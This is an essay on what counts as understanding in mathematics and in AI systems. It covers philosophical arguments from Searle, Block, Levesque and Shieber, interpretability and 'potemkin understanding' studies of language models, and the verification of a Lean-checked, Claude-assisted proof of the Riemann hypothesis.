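Avigad concludes that mathematical understanding consists of abilities to reason. People who understand a proof can justify each step and could also have found that proof or others like it. He notes that Henri Poincaré made a similar point in 1908, when he wrote that most people want to know why the steps of a proof come in one order rather than another. Understanding a concept also consists of many abilities. A student who understands groups, for example, can define a group, recognize new examples, tell different types apart and apply theorems about them. Such abilities matter because there are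 a huge number of possible steps at each point in a proof, and a mathematician with no sense of which to try would soon get lost.

The same account makes sense of progress in mathematics. Bernhard Riemann extended the zeta function to the complex numbers and worked out some of its properties. Number theorists say this allowed others to prove the prime number theorem in 1896. Avigad takes this to mean that Riemann's work gave mathematicians new abilities.

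Researchers in education often separate procedural knowledge, which lets a pupil carry out a calculation, from conceptual knowledge, which lets her apply it in unfamiliar settings. They tend to treat what pupils can do as a sign of understanding. Avigad thinks that a theory of mathematical understanding needs only a sufficiently detailed description of abilities, whether they belong to a brain, a program or a whole community of mathematicians. A machine could therefore understand mathematics in his sense. Searle would reply that Avigad has described only behavior. Avigad's standard is still demanding, since proving one theorem is not enough to show understanding. A system would also have to prove related theorems, notice analogies and recognize which definitions are useful.

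In *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics* (1994), William Thurston argues that mathematicians succeed when they help people think more clearly about mathematics, and that a count of theorems is a poor measure of this. He lists many ways to think about the derivative, including as a rate of change, the slope of a tangent and a rule for manipulating symbols. These are logically equivalent, but a person who knows several of them can do more than a person who knows only one.

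Thurston also discusses the theorem that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with a massive computer calculation, and the proof was controversial. Thurston thought few people seriously doubted the result and that the controversy showed "a continuing desire for human understanding of a proof". He had seen something similar without computers. Early in his career he proved a series of strong theorems about foliations, which are ways of slicing a space into layers, and within a few years most other mathematicians had left the field. He came to think he had given them results when they also wanted his ways of thinking. A machine could cause mathematicians to leave a field in the same way, even if it understood the mathematics well by Avigad's standard.

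### Three tiers in language models

Avigad sets aside how a system produces its abilities, but *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) looks there for evidence of understanding. Like Kvanvig and Grimm, Beckmann and Queloz start from the idea that understanding means seeing connections. They use studies of the internal workings of language models to distinguish three tiers of understanding.

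The lowest tier is conceptual understanding, in which a model connects different descriptions of the same thing. A model turns each piece of text it reads into a long list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have found that some directions in this space, which they call features, correspond to particular things. In the model Claude 3 Sonnet, one feature became active for descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and for pictures of it, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge. This shows that the model uses the feature to produce its answers, rather than the feature merely being correlated with mentions of the bridge.

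At the middle tier, which Beckmann and Queloz call state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects such features into facts, for example by linking the bridge to San Francisco. It may also track changing facts, as a small model did with the pieces on the board in a game of Othello. The highest tier is principled understanding, in which a model replaces many memorized cases with one compact procedure that produces them all. This is close to what Wilkenfeld means by compression. The best example is a very small model that learned a general method for addition on a circle, like adding hours on a clock.

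Larger models rarely rely on a single procedure. When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates that the answer is around 92, another finds that it ends in 95, and a third finds that it ends in 5. The model combines them and answers 95. Beckmann and Queloz call this a "motley mix" of mechanisms, which vary greatly in quality and mostly work independently. Some are only memorized answers or crude rules of thumb, and they can outweigh the better ones. For instance, researchers found a mechanism that correctly checks whether a conclusion follows from its premises, but other mechanisms that respond to how plausible the premises sound can override it. The model is then more likely to reject a valid argument because its premises are implausible.

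So we can't tell from even a long run of correct answers which mechanisms produced them. People also mix rules of thumb with principles, and the pupil may well check her answer by its size and its last digit. Beckmann and Queloz reply that people can override their rules of thumb and try to explain many facts with few principles, whereas the models in these studies had little central control of this kind. Their evidence comes from models much weaker than those of late 2026, and the clearest case of a principle comes from a tiny one, so newer models may be better organized.

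How much the mixture matters depends on the account of understanding. The number of mechanisms would not matter to Searle, or to Avigad, who would ask only whether the model can do everything that a person who understands addition can do. By Wilkenfeld's standard, three overlapping mechanisms are worse than a single rule that could do the same work, though they are still far more compact than a table of every sum.

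## The argument from superhuman performance to understanding

If a mathematician proved a theorem that had defeated everyone else, hardly anyone would ask whether she understood mathematics. Many people reason about AI systems in the same way. Their argument has three premises:

1. A person could perform at this level only by understanding the subject.
2. What holds of people here also holds of machines.
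3. The system performs at this level.

If all three are true, the system understands the subject, so anyone who denies that it does must reject at least one of them.

Philosophers have debated a similar argument since 1950, when the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine. The machine passes if the judge cannot reliably tell which is which. *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof* (2007), by the computer scientist Stuart Shieber, sets out the reasoning behind the test in two steps: an agent that passes can respond sensibly to what people say to it, and an agent that can do that is intelligent. Writers on the test often use "intelligence", "thought" and "understanding" interchangeably. Hector Levesque does so openly in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), because his argument doesn't depend on the differences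 between them.

### What success shows about a person

The case for premise 1 is that people have too little memory and time to succeed in any other way. There are about 8 billion possible multiplications of one five-digit number by another. Someone who memorized one answer a second, day and night, would need more than 250 years to learn them all. A person who reliably multiplies such numbers correctly must therefore have a method. The AI researcher Nouha Dziri makes the same assumption about language. In *AI’s understanding and reasoning skills can’t be assessed by current tests*, she told Ananya that, for humans, understanding comes before the ability to produce the correct text.

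Having a method is not quite the same as understanding, since a pupil can learn long multiplication by rote. People can also succeed by copying. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block describes someone who plays two chess grandmasters at once, with the white pieces on one board and the black pieces on the other. He waits for the first grandmaster's move and plays it against the second, then plays the second's reply against the first, and so on. In effect the grandmasters are playing each other, so he needs to know only how to move the pieces.

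A forecaster who copies the odds from a betting market is in the same position as Jones, and a trader who has a good year may have been lucky. Premise 1 is safest when there is nobody to copy from and luck cannot plausibly explain the result, as with a long proof of an open conjecture. A good forecasting score may meet neither condition.

### Routes that only machines have

People who accept premise 2 can appeal to fairness. We cannot look inside our colleagues' minds, and we credit them with understanding because of what they say and do. It seems arbitrary to ask for more from a machine that does the same things. Block imagines Martians who trade with us, make films we enjoy and write for our journals, but whose brains process information quite differently from ours. He agrees that it would be crude chauvinism to deny that they are intelligent.

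The main objection to premise 2, which doesn't rely on such chauvinism, is that machines can succeed in ways that people cannot, and some of these ways need no understanding. In chess, for example, computers have worked out the result of every position with up to seven pieces, more than 400 trillion in all. A program can play these endings perfectly, which no grandmaster can do, just by looking up its moves in tables of these results. Exhaustive search can also succeed without understanding, as the search that refuted Euler's conjecture showed.

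Language models can also have stored answers. Ananya reports that OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4's training data included parts of two well-known tests. Even without stored answers, a model may find clues that a test's designers overlooked. In one example from the Winograd Schema Challenge, a system reads that a tree has crashed through the roof of a house and that the owner must "get it removed", and has to say whether "it" means the tree or the roof. Replacing "removed" with "repaired" changes the answer from the tree to the roof. A person uses knowledge of trees and roofs to answer, but a model may only need to have seen "repaired" more often with "roof" than with "tree".

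Yanai Elazar and colleagues checked for such clues in 2021 by altering the sentences until they no longer made sense. The model RoBERTa still chose the expected answer at least 60% of the time, when guessing would give no more than 50%. In some cases it had scored over 80% on the original sentences, so these clues explain some of its success but perhaps not all.

These examples refute premise 2 as a general rule, but they do not show that every successful machine used such a route. Superhuman results also make one route, repeating what people have written, less likely. A machine that only did this could not give a proof that nobody had found. To give one, a machine would have to combine what people wrote in new ways, search for the proof, or do something else that people had not already done for it.

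### Whether the system performs at that level

Premise 3 must refer to the same level of performance as premise 1. Suppose a system beats the average adult on a test of common sense, and someone argues that only a person of exceptional insight could achieve a superhuman score. That argument uses "superhuman" in two different senses. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell warns of a related mistake, which is to treat a test named after a general ability as if it measured the whole ability. The Winograd test, for instance, measures how well a system matches pronouns to nouns.

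### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, brains, and programs* (Searle, 1980) responded to some researchers' claim that a program that could answer questions about a short story literally understood it. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burned and storms out without paying. Asked whether he ate it, the program could answer that he did not, although the story doesn't say so.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a story and questions in Chinese, a language he doesn't know. He uses a rule book in English to choose which Chinese symbols to hand back, based only on the shapes of the symbols he receives. His answers are as convincing as a native speaker's, but he still understands no Chinese. A computer that runs the same rules as a program does only what he does, so he concludes that it doesn't understand Chinese either.

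The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system may understand Chinese even if he does not. Searle answers that if he memorized the rules and did everything in his head, he would contain the whole system and still understand no Chinese.

This answer is weaker than it looks, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks. A person's pupil can be round although the person is not. If memorizing the rules had created something in Searle's head that understood Chinese, he might not be aware of it. Searle finds this idea absurd. He adds that the only reason to believe it is that the system gives the right answers, and that his opponents cannot simply assume right answers are enough, because that is what is in dispute. He is right about what they cannot assume.

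The thought experiment establishes that someone can carry out a program without understanding what its symbols mean. To conclude that no program understands, Searle also needs the claim that a computer has nothing relevant that the man lacks. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* quotes him making this claim explicitly. If he is right, premise 2 fails for every computer, whether it answers questions about hamburgers or proves the Riemann hypothesis.

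The man in the room does not undermine premise 1, because no real person could do his job. A language model with 100 billion adjustable numbers does about 200 billion steps of arithmetic for each word or part of a word it writes. A person doing one step a second without a break would need about 6,000 years to produce one.

### Block's conversation machine

Block's own thought experiment doesn't rely on claims about symbols and meaning. He imagines a team of programmers who list every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side always replies sensibly. They might write the replies that Block's Aunt Bertha would give. When a judge types a sentence, a machine searches their list for conversations that begin with that sentence, picks one and types its next line. When the judge replies, the machine searches for conversations that begin with all three sentences, and so on.

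This machine would respond sensibly to anything a judge could type in an hour. Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, a programmer thought of it and wrote it down. He concludes that intelligence cannot just be the capacity to respond sensibly; it also depends on how a system produces its responses.

Block's argument is convincing as a point about definitions. Two systems could give the same answers to every question while only one of them understood anything. Shieber, who defends Turing's test, accepts that Block is right in principle. But it doesn't follow that any actual machine answers without understanding, or that we should suspect one of doing so. Someone could in principle pass every medical exam by guessing, but nobody distrusts doctors for that reason.

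Block considers the objection that his machine would be too big. He assumes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which gives 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, far more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a logically possible counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He also suggests that a machine might need only a smaller table and some tricks to do as well as most people, since people misread questions, lose interest and ramble.

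### Levesque's room and the reply from size

Levesque thinks the size of the table changes what we should conclude, and he uses a simpler task to show why. A man who cannot add sits in a room and receives lists of twenty ten-digit numbers. His book, Book A, has a chapter for every possible first number, a section in each chapter for every possible second number, and so on through the twentieth, where it gives the sum. The man always gives the right answer without adding anything.

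Book A would need 10²⁰⁰ entries. Levesque puts the number of atoms in the universe at about 10¹⁰⁰, which is higher than most estimates, but each atom would still have to hold 10¹⁰⁰ sums. Storing only some of the answers would not help either. With 10²⁰ entries, roughly the most that anyone could store when he wrote, the book would have a 1 in 10¹⁸⁰ chance of containing a randomly chosen list.

A second book, Book B, is a pamphlet with a table for adding two single digits and instructions for using it repeatedly. To add 7 to 58, for example, the man looks up 7 and 8 and finds 15. He writes down the 5, looks up 1 and 5 to get 6, and writes the 6 to the left to make 65. He follows similar instructions to work down each column of the list in turn. Levesque says a man who memorizes this book has learned to add.

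Levesque then asks whether some other trick could produce the sums. Book C uses a huge table of the sums of any two ten-digit numbers and combines the results. He argues that this is still addition, with ten billion digits instead of ten. In his view, any book small enough to exist must split the numbers up, work on the pieces and combine the results, and we would call any such procedure addition. He concludes that if nobody can fake a sum of twenty numbers, faking an unlimited conversation in Chinese is even less plausible.

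Shieber calculated the longest conversation that a table filling the universe could handle. He assumed that the smallest region physics allows could hold one bit (a single yes-or-no choice), and rounded the total up to 10²⁰⁰ bits. Each extra bit in the judge's messages doubles the number of messages the table must cover, so it can't cover messages longer than about 670 bits. English carries about one bit per letter, so 670 bits is about 140 words, or less than a minute of speech. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), Shieber lowered the limit to about 27 seconds, because signals would take too long to cross a very large store.

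These figures barely depend on the details of the physics. If the universe could hold 10¹²⁰⁰ bits, the table would still fail within about four minutes. Daniel Dennett made a less exact version of this reply in 1985, when he argued that people greatly underestimate the abilities a machine would need to pass Turing's test.

The reply works only when the number of possible questions is enormous and the tester can choose any of them. A system that has seen an exam with 100 fixed questions can pass it from memory. The reply also doesn't apply to chess positions with seven pieces, which a computer can play by looking up moves in a table. But the full game has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions, too many for any computer to play all of it this way.

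Even where the reply rules out a table, it shows only that the system has a compact method, which may not amount to understanding. Levesque admits that the man who learns Book B might never have heard of addition and might not know that the symbols stand for numbers. He knows how to add in the sense that a pocket calculator does. He could not explain why carrying works, which Hills's account requires for understanding, or say how the sum depends on the numbers, which Grimm's requires. The reply comes closer to showing understanding on an account like Wilkenfeld's, which ties understanding to compression.

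Levesque also does not prove that every compact method for a task must resemble the one people use. The claim is plausible for addition, which has a simple structure. But a system that predicts elections or trades shares could combine hundreds of rules of thumb, each fairly compact and none much like an understanding of politics or business.

### Whether broad performance is all there is

Some philosophers think that performing well enough at a wide enough range of tasks settles whether a system understands. Shieber illustrates this view with two remarks. "Peter isn't really sick, he's faking it" makes sense, because an illness has a hidden cause that may be absent. But if Pietro has just chatted with you for an hour in perfect Italian, it would be silly to say that he isn't really fluent and is faking it, because speaking like that is what fluency is. Turing's defenders believe that intelligence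 is like fluency, while Searle and Block believe that it is more like an illness.

Functionalists, who became influential after Turing's time, define a mental state by its causal role. Pain, for example, is the state that injuries cause and that makes people wince and want relief. On this view, a machine could have mental states whatever it was made of. But functionalists can still agree with Block that his machine isn't intelligent, because they consider the roles of a system's internal states as well as its answers. Nothing in the machine plays the role of a belief that Aunt Bertha could use in one conversation and revise in another.

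Judges who rely on conversation alone can also be gullible. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone mentioned their father, it might ask what else came to mind when they thought of him. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Language models imitate people far better. In a 2025 study by Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, judges chatted for five minutes with a person and with GPT-4.5, which had been told to play a character, and they took the model for the person 73% of the time. By Shieber's calculation, no lookup table could have kept up a conversation for that long, but a five-minute chat may still be too narrow to show understanding.

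The view is hard to apply to formal tasks because it requires breadth. Turing's judge could ask about anything, but a chess engine only has to choose moves. People who share Turing's view can therefore deny that Stockfish understands chess, since it cannot explain a plan to a beginner or say why a rule change would spoil the game. If they say a system understands mathematics, it will be because the system can also explain its proofs, correct other people's and suggest what to try next.

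### The argument as a question of odds

Success can be good evidence of understanding even if it is not proof. The philosopher James Moor proposed in 1976 that we should treat Turing's test as a source of evidence. Bayes' rule shows how strong such evidence is:

posterior odds = prior odds × P(success | understands) / P(success | does not understand)

The prior odds express how likely we thought it was, before the test, that the system or person understood the subject. The fraction compares the success rate of those who understand with the success rate of those who don't.

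Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the prior odds that a person understands a subject are 1:9, a probability of 10%, and that someone who understands it passes the test with probability 0.9. Someone who doesn't understand it has almost no other way to pass, so suppose they pass with probability 0.001. The fraction is 900, and the posterior odds are 100:1, a probability of about 99%. Now suppose a machine takes the same test, with the same prior odds and the same probability of passing if it understands. Without understanding, it could still pass with probability 0.3, because it may have stored answers or found a shortcut. The fraction is then only 3, and the posterior odds are 1:3, a probability of 25%, compared with 99% for a person who also passed.

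This framing also shows where people disagree. Searle assigns zero prior odds of understanding to any system that merely runs a program, and no evidence can raise them, because zero times any number is zero. Block's machine shows that the chance of success without understanding is above zero in principle. Levesque and Shieber reply that stored answers add almost nothing to that chance when the questions are varied enough. For someone who thinks broad enough performance is understanding, that chance is zero by definition.

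Success at an extremely hard task can be strong evidence of understanding even if most people who understand the subject would fail. Thousands of mathematicians have understood a great deal about prime numbers without proving the Riemann hypothesis. If one in a thousand people who understand a subject would solve a problem, and one in a million who don't understand it would, then a solution multiplies the odds that the solver understands it by 1,000.

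Repeating a test rules out luck quickly. Shieber calculates that a system able to handle fewer than half of all possible conversations has at most about a 1 in 500 chance of handling more than 75 out of 100 chosen at random, and at most about a 1 in 10²⁷ chance of handling more than 750 out of 1,000. But if the machine in the example passed by using a shortcut that works every time, it will pass the same kind of test again, so a second success adds no evidence that it understands. A different test that a machine using the shortcut would pass only 1% of the time is much more useful. If a system that understands would again pass with probability 0.9, success on this test raises the odds that the machine understands from 1:3 to 30:1.

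### Potemkin understanding

*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) examines premise 2 with a theory of why exams work for people. An exam can ask only a few of the possible questions about a concept, but it works because people misunderstand concepts in a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables, instead of 5, 7 and 5, will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so one or two questions will reveal the mistake.

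To make this exact, they treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0). One function, f*, is correct. A "keystone" is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer correctly only if their interpretation is f*. If a model answers every keystone question correctly but differs from f* elsewhere, it has what they call potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend. They conclude that a human exam is a valid test for models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

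"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as the haiku, the Nash equilibrium and the sunk cost fallacy. Each model first defined a concept, then had to judge whether examples fitted it, produce an example under given constraints, and edit an example so that it did or did not fit. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme, but then completed a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said that the word didn't rhyme.

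The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They also misjudged about 28% of the examples they were shown. This last result is reported as a failure rate of 0.55 because guessing would be wrong half the time, and the researchers doubled the error rate so that guessing would score 1.

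A correct definition is therefore weak evidence that a model understands a concept. Suppose the models understood half of the concepts and defined all of those correctly. To reach 94.2% overall, they must also have correctly defined about 88% of the rest. A correct definition would then multiply the odds that a model understands the concept by only about 1.13.

In a second experiment, the researchers asked each model for an example or a non-example of a concept, and later asked the same model whether what it had written fitted the concept. GPT-4o scored 0.64 on the doubled scale, meaning it contradicted itself about 32% of the time. In a third experiment, models wrote new questions related to ones they had answered correctly, answered them and then graded the answers. Claude 3.5, for example, correctly worked out that two people whose great-grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then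 marked the answer wrong. The average score was 0.62, meaning the models' grades disagreed with their answers in about 31% of cases. Mancoridis and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because a model may also approve its own wrong answers.

The experiments lack an important comparison with people doing the same tasks. The paper gives examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, but it does not measure how often people who can define a concept fail to use it. Many people can define a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one. The psychology questions also depend on judgment. Three psychologists voted on whether a Reddit post showed a bias such as "naive cynicism", and a model's answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority.

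Some failures may also have little to do with the concept being tested. Language models process text in chunks that often contain several letters, which makes it harder for them to count syllables or recognize rhymes. Firestone's warning about unrelated obstacles applies here, though not to mistakes about Nash equilibria. A definition is also a rather easy keystone, since a pupil can memorize one. The researchers partly answered this objection by also requiring models to judge several examples correctly, but the models that passed this stricter test did only modestly better on further examples.

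Their condition for a valid exam is stricter than it needs to be. A model could misunderstand haikus in a way that no person would, such as by thinking they must have a hundred lines, and an ordinary exam question would still reveal the mistake. An exam is valid for models as long as it would reveal any misunderstanding a model might have. Designers of exams for people have no reason to check this, so anyone who gives the exam to a model needs to.

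All the models in these experiments date from 2024 or early 2025, so the figures should not be applied to the much stronger models of late 2026. The few models trained to reason at length before answering had mixed results. OpenAI's o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 hardly ever contradicted themselves about their own examples, with scores of 0.03 and 0.04. But o3-mini scored 0.66 when it graded its own answers, slightly worse than average, and DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, tying for last place.

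## Proofs: what a computer-checked result shows

There are 78,498 prime numbers below a million. A standard formula called the logarithmic integral predicts about 130 too many. The Riemann hypothesis limits the formula's error. The limit is about 550 at a million, and beyond that it grows only slightly faster than the square root of the number.

Riemann stated the hypothesis in terms of the zeta function. When the real part of s is greater than 1, this function is the sum

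ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and Riemann extended it to the other complex numbers. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis states that every other zero has a real part of exactly 1/2. Mathematicians had known since the 1890s that these zeros lie less than 1/2 away from that line. AI then reduced the distance to at most 3/8, as Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, mentions.

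Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, found a proof of the hypothesis with the company's model Claude and released it on November 20, 2026. It also covers the generalized Riemann hypothesis for a family of related functions, which are used to study, for example, the primes that end in 7. He posted 175,187 Lean files, about 17 million lines, and a four-page note, but no paper explaining the proof. Reading the code at one line a second during working hours would take more than two years.

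### What Alpöge did and what Claude did

The proof derives from one that Sergei Stepanov devised for a related problem about curves, in which polynomials take the place of whole numbers. His method uses the fact that a polynomial of degree 12 has at most 12 zeros, counting a zero that occurs three times as three. If every zero occurs three times, there can be at most four. Stepanov built a polynomial with a zero that occurred many times at every point he wanted to count, so its degree limited how many points there could be.

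To find out how many times a zero occurs, mathematicians differentiate the polynomial. Nobody can differentiate a whole number, so the method seemed to have no counterpart for ordinary primes. Alpöge writes in his note that he had seen two ideas work together in a simpler setting and guided Claude to the part of number theory where they might do so again. There they used theta lifts, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each lift imitates one more repetition of a zero. Claude suggested using a chain of √X lifts for a sum over the numbers up to X, or a thousand lifts for a sum up to a million. Alpöge chose this suggestion, out of dozens, as the one that would most astonish other mathematicians.

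From then on, Alpöge writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The later steps use automorphic forms on higher-rank groups, which are functions with certain symmetries, and he has little mastery of them. He released the proof before he had learned much of the mathematics around it. For the steps where Claude was the expert, his timeline paraphrases a summary that Claude wrote, and he warns that this part may make no sense. Alpöge works for Anthropic, so he has a reason to praise Claude, but doing so also gives away credit for the most famous result of his career.

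### What the checks established

Eight days before the release, Kevin Buzzard posted four questions on Xena to ask about any Lean proof, especially one written by AI. Does the formal statement match the one people mean? Does the code compile? Does the code prove that statement? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's kernel?

Mathlib already contained the statement of the Riemann hypothesis, so neither Alpöge nor Claude could have worded it to make the proof easier. The statement is that if ζ(s) = 0, s is not −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The "+ 1" is needed because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, the same convention that made Buzzard's two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem wrong. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib had to assign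 one.

A reader also needs to know that the function Mathlib calls zeta is the one Riemann meant. Mathlib contains proofs that this function equals the sum above when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it can be differentiated everywhere except at 1. Only Riemann's function has both properties. People can check a definition this way without reading its details, though they still need to know which properties to check.

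Compiling code on this scale takes unusually powerful computers. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to examine its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, his own machine ran out of memory, and he needed one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The Lean and Mathlib communities report that dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof within a day and got the same result. They also wrote a separate file that contains only the statement of the theorem and depends only on Mathlib. Two programs confirmed that this statement is identical to the theorem at the end of Alpöge's library. Without this check, a changed definition in the 17 million lines of code might have gone unnoticed.

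The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026, Lean's kernel accepted a proof by Ramana Kumar that the conjecture is false, and so did a second checker, Nanoda. The proof was wrong and exploited a bug. Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, says he knows of no case in which an independent checker caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

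Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes one called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory contains none. This is somewhat circular, because Claude wrote both con-leche and the proof, under close human supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. Compiler bugs could also still cause errors. The developers therefore had a second version made in another programming language, and other people have written further checkers. The Collatz episode shows that two checkers can fail on the same proof, but each additional one makes a shared failure less likely.

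The Riemann proof passed all of these checks. Michael Rubinstein, a number theorist at the University of Waterloo, also ran his own check and published the scripts so that others could repeat it. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he reports that every file compiled, that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that Nanoda accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and intermediate results behind them. The Association for Human Mathematics objected in its *AHM Statement on the Announced Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that no mathematician could confirm the proof "with full certainty". Hardly any long proof would meet that standard, and these checks leave less room for error than a human referee usually does.

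### Where the formal statement is harder to check

Few theorems can be stated as briefly as the Riemann hypothesis. Buzzard mentions a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a major open problem in geometry when he wrote, that relies on more than 10,000 lines of new definitions. The company Axiom has formalized another example, the classification of finite simple groups. To confirm that Axiom's theorem matches what mathematicians mean, someone would have to read about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the difficult ones carefully.

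He thinks the best evidence that Axiom's statement is right is the proof its system found. If the definition of one group were wrong, the list of groups would probably be incomplete, the theorem would be false, and no proof would exist. This reasoning works for mistakes that make a statement false, but not for those that make it too easy, because then a proof exists and the kernel accepts it.

Sometimes the code omits the main result. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 AI-written papers, of which 290 came with Lean code. Buzzard found that in about 38 of those, the code never states the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, in full generality, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper's fifth section. OpenAI never said the code proved more than that, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside a result may still believe the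 check covered the whole paper.

### From code to mathematics people can read

Claude could have written out the Riemann proof, but the text would have been unreadable. Alpöge looked at a version that he said ran to more than 250,000 pages. Its first theorem began by noting that a number other than 1/2 must be larger or smaller than 1/2. He later said the page count was a joke and that he had made the text long on purpose. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real length at about 60,000 pages and reports that Alpöge expects most of it to be unnecessary.

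He seems to have been right about the Lean code too. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, working with colleagues at Anthropic and with Claude, posted a version in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original's length. It proves the same five theorems, and all six kernels that Rubinstein tried accepted it. Sernau's group also posted an edition meant for readers. At about 300,000 lines, it is about four times as long as the compact version, so making a proof shorter doesn't necessarily make it clearer.

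Rubinstein has started to explain the proof in a guide written in the style of classical number theory, with the help of three AI systems. The first version had 164 pages and the next, a day later, had 265. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound for a weighted sum over powers of primes, and two estimates that it proves from published theorems. The guide reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but proves none of them outright. The Lean proof is complete, so the theorem is not in doubt, but the hardest part of the argument still has no full account in ordinary mathematics.

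Other mathematicians are also working on explaining the proof. Bartosz Naskręcki has put a guide to its route online. In December, a talk about the proof by the number theorist Jack Thorne nearly overfilled a lecture theater in Cambridge, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Much work remains. A few days after the release, Buzzard said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true" (quoted in McBurnett, 2026, *After the heroes*).

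### Whether a proof has to be readable

The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede (2026) argue in *After Math* that a genuine proof must be both logical and intelligible. A logical proof is a valid chain of steps that a machine can check. An intelligible proof contains ideas that mathematicians can grasp, explain to each other and use again. De Toffoli and Duede therefore think that mathematicians should not call a result a genuine proof if a machine can check it but people cannot understand it. They were writing about an AI result on the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, and compared the bare answer to "42", the answer to life, the universe and everything that a computer gives in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*.

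De Toffoli and Duede also argue, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, that a proof is special because it lets people believe a theorem without taking anyone's word for it. In practice mathematicians trust each other all the time, but in principle any of them could check a proof alone, and nobody can do that with the 17 million lines of the Riemann result.

This last argument is weaker than the first. Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat Rubinstein's checks, and would then have to trust the computer but not Alpöge. Most mathematicians take the classification of finite simple groups largely on trust, yet few would deny that it has a proof. It would also be odd if the existence of a proof depended on its readers, because the Riemann argument would then become a proof if number theorists came to understand it in 2028, even though no line of it had changed.

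The argument about ideas is stronger, because mathematicians want more than a guarantee. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for each of seven problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, and De Toffoli and Duede quote its explanation that a proof provides understanding as well as certainty. They also accept that an argument can be readable but unreliable. An example appeared the same day Alpöge released an argument that mathematicians could check but not read. Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, posted a 940-page draft proof of the same hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had found problems in it.

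In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Terence Tao (2026) ranks three AI-assisted results by how far people have "digested" them. A result about the Euler equations for fluids without friction comes first, with a human-readable proof and a Lean version. The Navier-Stokes result comes second because its strategy is clear (build an approximate solution by computer, then show that an exact one lies close by), but the paper needs rewriting. The Riemann proof comes last because it exists only in Lean. Tao expects it to take some time to digest and is glad that there is at least a human author to ask.

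Scott Aaronson takes a similar view. According to Torres, he expected the proof to stand because a Lean certificate is the strongest check available, and he thinks extracting the ideas will take years. Thomas Hales, who led the formalization of his own proof of the Kepler conjecture about stacking spheres, however, values consistency and reliability above all in mathematics, as he explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). By his standard, the Lean proof already supplies what matters most.

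Tao (2026) does not think that digestion will happen automatically. Early in September 2026, five days before OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, he warned that an AI-generated solution could spoil a problem as a source of further advances. He used Navier-Stokes as his example. Engineers and weather forecasters can already calculate fluid behavior accurately enough for their purposes, so mathematicians valued the problem mainly for the methods they would have to invent to solve it. A solution without usable methods takes away the reason to look for them.

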